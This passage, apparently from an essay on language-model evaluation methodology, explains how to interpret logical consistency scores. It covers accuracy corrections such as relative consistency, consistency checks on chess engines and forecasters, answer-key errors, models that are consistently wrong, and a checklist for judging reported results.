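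Junias and Pacheco report a case in which the question was what could have a hot handle and the right option was "cast iron skillet and baking tray". The model accepted both of these atomic answers (scores of 0.98 and 0.64), but it also accepted both in "metal saucepan and plastic container" (0.98 and 0.92). Only one option could be right, so the solver had to reject something the model had accepted. Rejecting the baking tray carried the smallest penalty, so the solver discarded that correct judgment and kept the mistaken one about the plastic container.

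Even a perfect solver can lower accuracy if it treats a model's best guesses as assertions. When a model is unsure, its most likely answers to related questions may contradict each other even if its probabilities are coherent, and forcing them to agree replaces some of them with less likely answers. A solver that works with probabilities can avoid this by first making them coherent and then choosing the most likely answer to each question.

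An evaluator should test a system both with and without the repair. If an answer key exists, the evaluator should also count how many wrong answers the repair corrected and how many right answers it made wrong, because either kind of change can increase consistency.

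## What a consistency score says about reasoning

A set-level score depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and the questions form 100 pairs. It could get anywhere from 60 pairs entirely right, if its 40 wrong answers are all in different pairs, to 80, if they fall two to a pair. If its errors were independent, it would get about 64 pairs right (100 × 0.8 × 0.8), so a set-level score of 64 out of 100 provides no information beyond its accuracy.

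### Correcting for accuracy

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose *relative consistency*, a score that corrects for a model's accuracy. It is the probability that an imaginary model with the same number of right answers, scattered at random over the same pairs of questions, would get no more pairs entirely right than the real model does.

For example, suppose a model answers eight of ten questions correctly, and the questions form five pairs. The two errors can fall in 45 ways. In 5 of these, both errors are in the same pair, which leaves four pairs entirely correct. In the other 40, the errors are in different pairs, which leaves three. A model with four correct pairs has a relative consistency of 100%, and a model with three has 40/45, or 89%. Three is the worst possible result here, so a high relative consistency means little when there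 are few pairs.

In general, if a model gives *a* right answers to *n* pairs of questions, the probability that exactly *c* pairs are entirely right is

C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) × 2^(*a* − 2*c*) / C(2*n*, *a*)

C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* things from *n*. The first factor counts the ways to choose the pairs that are entirely right, the second does the same for the pairs with one right answer, and the power of 2 counts the ways to choose which answer is right in each of those. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities for every value of *c* up to the model's own. With 160 right answers out of 200, relative consistency is 5% for 61 entirely right pairs, 65% for 64 and 98% for 67, so a few pairs make a large difference.

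Two models with nearly the same set-level score can differ greatly in relative consistency. Johnson and Marasović recalculated published results for a model that analyzes the grammar of sentences and another that answers questions about a text. The first got 17.3% of pairs right with an accuracy of 55.3%, and the second got 17.6% right with an accuracy of 40.1%. If their errors had been independent, they would have gotten about 31% and 16% of pairs right. Relative consistency was close to 0 for the first model and 97.8% for the second.

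A value near 0 means the errors are spread over more pairs than chance would produce. This happens if the two questions in a pair need opposite answers and the model tends to give the same answer to both. A model that always answers "yes" gets one question right in every such pair, so its accuracy is 50% but it gets no pair entirely right.

High values are harder to interpret because the calculation assumes that all questions are equally difficult. Suppose a model always gets 50 easy pairs right, and in 50 hard pairs it has a 60% chance of getting each question right, independently of the other. Its overall accuracy is 80%, and on average it gets 68 pairs right (50 + 50 × 0.36). That result has a relative consistency above 99%, although the model has no tendency to make its answers fit together.

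The same arithmetic applies to larger sets. ConsistencyBench averages 3.86 questions per set, so if GPT-4.1's errors were independent, its accuracy of 83.0% would lead to about 49% of sets being entirely right (0.83 to the power of 3.86). *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* reports a set-level score of 46.7%. If a model passes a set only when every answer is right, independent errors would account for about 34 of the 36 points between GPT-4.1's accuracy and its set-level score. The gap for other models is as large as 57 points, but independent errors in sets of this size can't produce a gap above 46 points at any accuracy. Some models' errors must therefore be spread across more sets than independent errors would be, perhaps because of a bias towards one answer.

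Researchers sometimes draw conclusions about reasoning from a similar gap between repeated calls. *BrainBench* (2026) compares a model's accuracy with the share of questions it answers correctly in all ten runs, and treats the difference as a measure of how reliably the model reasons. An accuracy of 80% and a ten-run score of 50% could mean that the model always gets half the questions right and has a 60% chance on each of the others. We could then estimate from the scores how many questions the model is unsure about, but not whether it reasons badly about them or lacks a fact it needs.

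### Checks where nobody can grade the answers

The best argument for consistency checks is that they can find errors when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) demonstrated this with chess programs, which play far better than the people who might check their judgments. Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns or castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning, so the rating shouldn't change either.

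Among 200,000 such positions, the largest difference in evaluation between equivalent boards exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that was a blunder. After that move, it gave Black a 0% chance. A beginner can tell that the two estimates can't both be right.

The researchers also tested GPT-4's forecasts of future events. In 10.9% of pairs, its probabilities for an event and its negation added up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8. On questions testing Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, the inconsistency exceeded 0.2 in 58.8% of cases, though it was measured on a different scale. The researchers also repeated identical questions, and random variation explained less than a fifth of the large differences between GPT-4's answers to paraphrased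 questions.

Even when people disagree about the right answer, checks of this kind can also show that something is wrong with a model's decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 criminal suspects should get bail, then decided again after researchers made the suspects' records better or worse. In 78 cases, it refused bail at first but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record.

Fluri and colleagues also found that a targeted search uncovered up to nine times as many large violations in Leela as random sampling, so a low violation rate may partly reflect an easy selection of questions.

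### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Forecasts are a good test of whether consistency predicts accuracy, because the answers eventually become known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) compared forecasters built on eight language models. It measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. It measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

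The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "X and Y" is within its allowed range | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "X" and "not X" sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "X or Y" is within its allowed range | 0.14 | −0.24 |
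| P(X or Y) + P(X and Y) = P(X) + P(Y) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

For comparison, the forecasters' error rates on MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, so the combined checks predicted accuracy slightly better than a knowledge test. But the "or" checks barely predicted accuracy, and negation gave opposite results on the two sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, and they note that better models may be better at both tasks.

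A later test found a much closer link for merged events. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models the past 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked, in separate calls, for the probability of each range and of every combination of two or three. The ranges don't overlap and together cover every possible return, so the probability of a combination should exactly equal the sum of the probabilities of its ranges.

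Their incoherence score is the smallest amount by which every probability could move to make the set coherent. In one case, a model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. The first two add up to 0.0334 less than the third, so raising each of them by about 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent. The average score ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

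Part of this link between coherence and accuracy may be mechanical. Next-day stock returns are very hard to predict, so a model can do little better than give sensible base rates. Random errors in those rates make the forecasts less coherent and also raise the Brier score. The correlation might be weaker on questions where accuracy depends more on knowledge. Irrelevant details in the prompt could also make the incoherence ten times as large.

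If inconsistency caused inaccuracy, removing it should help. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini by replacing its forecasts with nearby consistent ones. The new forecasts satisfied the chosen check better, but they weren't reliably more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several repairs of GPT-5.1's forecasts:

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in partition violations |
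|---|---|---|
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Language model trained to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |

A contradiction can help locate an error, but correcting it takes other information. The two methods that removed every violation did less for accuracy than simple averaging, and one made accuracy worse. The trained model did best because it had access to the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Its training also rewarded accurate forecasts directly, so consistency alone doesn't explain the gain.

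### Errors in the answer key

An accuracy score is only as reliable as the answer key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong in all 63 of the cases the researchers settled, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them.

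This method compares different models' answers to one question, so it doesn't test logical consistency. It also misses most answer-key errors. An earlier expert review corrected 85 answer keys in the same questions, and all 12 models' answers differed from the original key in only 34 of those cases.

Logical checks can also help find errors in the answer key. If the keyed answers to two linked questions contradict each other, at least one is wrong. A check that only compares a model's answers with each other doesn't use the key, so errors in the key don't affect it.

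By contrast, a set-level score that requires every answer to be right is especially vulnerable to wrong answer keys. Stanford AI Lab cites an error rate of up to 5% for GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and reports that revising the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest. If 5% of keys were wrong at random, about 19% of four-question sets would contain a wrong key, and a perfect model would fail all of those sets.

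### Models that are consistently wrong

The main objection to consistency scores is that a model can repeat the same mistake in every version of a question. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about finance. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing, translating and negating, with three variants for each way. They then scored how well each model's answers agreed, from 0 to 1.

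| Agreement | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

The odds of an error were about eight times as high when the model's answers disagreed. But 60% of all errors were in the group with high agreement, and in 78% of those errors the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Keeping only the answers with high agreement would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

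Agreement between answers is even weaker evidence that they are correct when the questions are hard. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when eight candidate answers to a medical question agreed, they were wrong in 13–22% of cases on three benchmarks and in 79% on a benchmark of expert questions. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), two versions of Jev chose the same option in all eight orders of the options on 58–59% of questions, and 37–38% of those answers were wrong.

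These studies mostly test whether a model repeats its answers, which is the weakest kind of check. A model with a wrong belief can give the same wrong answer to any number of paraphrases, but its answers may conflict when an evaluator asks about the belief's consequences. Zhang and colleagues' score counts identical answers to a question and its negation as agreement, whereas a logical check would count them as a contradiction. Logical checks still can't find every error, because false beliefs can be consistent with each other.

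An evaluator can reduce the problem by adding outside information. *Unanimously Wrong* gave models retrieved evidence that contradicted their unanimous answers. The majority then moved away from a wrong answer in 14–27% of cases, but from a right one in only 3–6%. Comparing models can also help. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), ranking Qwen2.5-7B's answers by their agreement with two large models from other families placed a right answer above a wrong one 77% of the time, compared with 65% when the ranking used agreement among 100 of its own samples. But Phi-3-mini showed no such gain, and different models share many errors. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 cases they had in common, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent.

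A consistent model may even be worse at judging its own work. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then judge whether it had that property. The more consistent models also repeated more of the clinical mistakes on a physician-checked list. This held after the researchers controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions.

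However, the comparison includes only ten models, and no individual model was more likely to repeat mistakes about the concepts on which it was more consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a tendency to approve whatever the model is shown, which would make a model consistent but also lead it to approve mistakes.

### Conflicting correlations

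Studies disagree about whether consistent models are generally more accurate. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six benchmarks, using five paraphrases of each question. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, those with more consistent answers were more accurate (correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models, the relationship was reversed (−0.51).

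Four of the smaller models had identical accuracy on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, which is what we would expect if each always chose the same option number. The researchers kept the options in their original order, so a model that did this would be perfectly consistent regardless of the question. Shuffling the options would have shown whether the models were doing this.

That explanation is incomplete, because models that do read the question can also be consistent and inaccurate. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, gave small models medical questions, each in five styles. Gemma 2 gave the same wrong answer in all five styles on 77 of 200 questions from one exam. Llama 3.2 was less consistent but more accurate on all three sets of questions.

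A correlation across models therefore depends on which models the researchers include. Adding models that always give the same answer weakens or reverses it. Comparing weak models with strong ones can produce a positive correlation even if consistency and accuracy have no direct connection. Researchers can learn more by comparing models of similar accuracy, or by changing one model's consistency and measuring the effect on its accuracy, as Noh and colleagues did when they trained d3-lite without an answer key.

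### Faulty questions and unfamiliar formats

A recorded contradiction can also come from an error in the questions. Programs and language models write many linked questions, and a supposed paraphrase may change the meaning or a supposed implication may have exceptions. These errors cause a larger share of recorded contradictions as models improve. If 2% of question sets are faulty and a model truly contradicts itself in 20%, about one recorded contradiction in eleven comes from a faulty set. If the model truly contradicts itself in only 2%, about half of them do.

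A good remedy is to have people review a random sample of the *failed* sets, where faulty questions are concentrated. The evaluator can then estimate how much of the violation rate comes from faulty questions and subtract it. Sampling from all sets is less efficient because reviewers spend most of their time on questions that caused no problem.

Models can also fail because they misunderstand an unusual format. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, interpreted LogiHard's "not III" differently from the meaning used in the answer key. This matters to anyone whose software uses that format, but it isn't evidence of bad reasoning. Evaluators can test for it by using the same format with trivial questions. A model that rejects "Paris or Madrid" as the capital of France has trouble with the format, because it surely knows the answer.

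### People contradict themselves too

People's probability judgments also violate additivity, so a violation can't show that a model is incapable of reasoning unless we say the same of people. But the rules don't depend on how people behave. A program that acts on incoherent probabilities can lose money whether or not a person would make the same mistake.

How consistent people are depends on the task. In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021), native speakers of English or Korean answered questions about language and then altered versions of them. They were highly consistent, although less accurate than the models on several tasks. Most of the models did badly on one of the two kinds of alteration. A human baseline from the same items given to the models is therefore much more useful than a general claim about how consistent people are.

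### Training on the checks

A consistency score is less informative once developers train or prompt models to pass the check. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both. The share of pairs with large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large differences between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and results for Bayes' rule didn't improve. The instruction helped GPT-4 pass one check without making its answers more consistent in general. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to every question.

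Enforcing consistency can raise or lower accuracy. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) adjusted a model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones without training it. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of statements and their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. The model was already guessing on the paraphrases, and making two guesses agree doesn't identify the correct answer.

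Developers can still use consistency as a training goal if evaluators hold some relations out of training. For example, if a model trained on merged options has learned something general, it should also do better on negation and implication. New wordings of the relation it was trained on are a weaker test. Passing many unrelated checks without becoming vague or less accurate is much harder than passing one, so it is better evidence of general learning.

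### Separating failed reasoning from other causes

A contradiction can have several causes, and only some involve reasoning in the ordinary sense of drawing a conclusion from what one already accepts. Asking the model a few more questions can usually narrow down the cause.

| Result of a follow-up test | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The model changes its answer when asked again in the same words | Random variation |
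| It changes its answer after a plain paraphrase | Sensitivity to wording |
| It gets atomic answers wrong, or keeps changing them | Missing knowledge |
| It fails the same format with trivial content | Misread format |
| Its atomic answers are stable and it handles the format, but it rejects what those answers imply | Failure to combine answers |

Only the last row supports a conclusion about reasoning. To draw that conclusion, an evaluator has to compare the model's compound answer with its own atomic answers. If the evaluator uses the answer key instead, a model that correctly combines its mistaken beliefs will look as if it can't reason. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* uses the right comparison, although some of the failures it counts may be coherent best guesses.

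Paired items help with the other rows. Two items can share the same facts and length but differ in one operator, such as "A or B" and "A and B". If the model does well on one and badly on the other, general ignorance of the subject can't explain the difference. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* provides a good example of how to account for random variation, because it measures contradictions under a fixed configuration before changing anything.

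d3-lite's answer about the guitar passes most of these tests. The model knew the position, and neither the order of the options nor the word "or" explains most of its violations across the benchmark. What remains is a failure to treat a merged option as the sum of its members. But d3-lite gives each option a score without writing out any steps, so it may not have attempted an inference at all. "It doesn't respect the meaning of 'or'" is a safer description than "it reasons badly".

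Another approach is to keep gaps in a model's knowledge from affecting the test. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so the first choice can't be a mistake, and the evaluator only has to check whether the model stays consistent with it. Greater size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics made models more consistent in their beliefs but increased their logical failures. "Consistency" and "reasoning" may therefore each cover several abilities that don't improve together.

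### Checklist for a reported score

1. Find the pass condition. If every answer must be right, the score is partly an accuracy score. If the answers only have to fit together, check how often the model declined to answer.
2. Raise the model's accuracy to the power of the average set size. If the result is close to the reported score, the score adds little. For pairs, calculate relative consistency, but remember that differences in difficulty raise it.
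3. Work out what a model would score if it always said "yes", always chose the first option or always answered 50%.
4. Look for a noise floor from repeated identical calls, and for a plain paraphrase as a control.
5. Check whether people reviewed the failed sets and how many of those sets were faulty. This matters most if the violation rate is only a few percent.
6. See whether the study asked for the atomic answers separately. Without them, a low score on compound options can't separate missing knowledge from a failure to combine answers.
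7. Look for people's results on the same items, with the same instructions. Ten answers per condition are too few for a firm comparison.
8. Ask whether the developers trained or prompted the model to pass this check. If so, rely on relations they left out.
9. When a study compares models, prefer comparisons at similar accuracy, and look for the accuracy figure next to every claimed gain in consistency.
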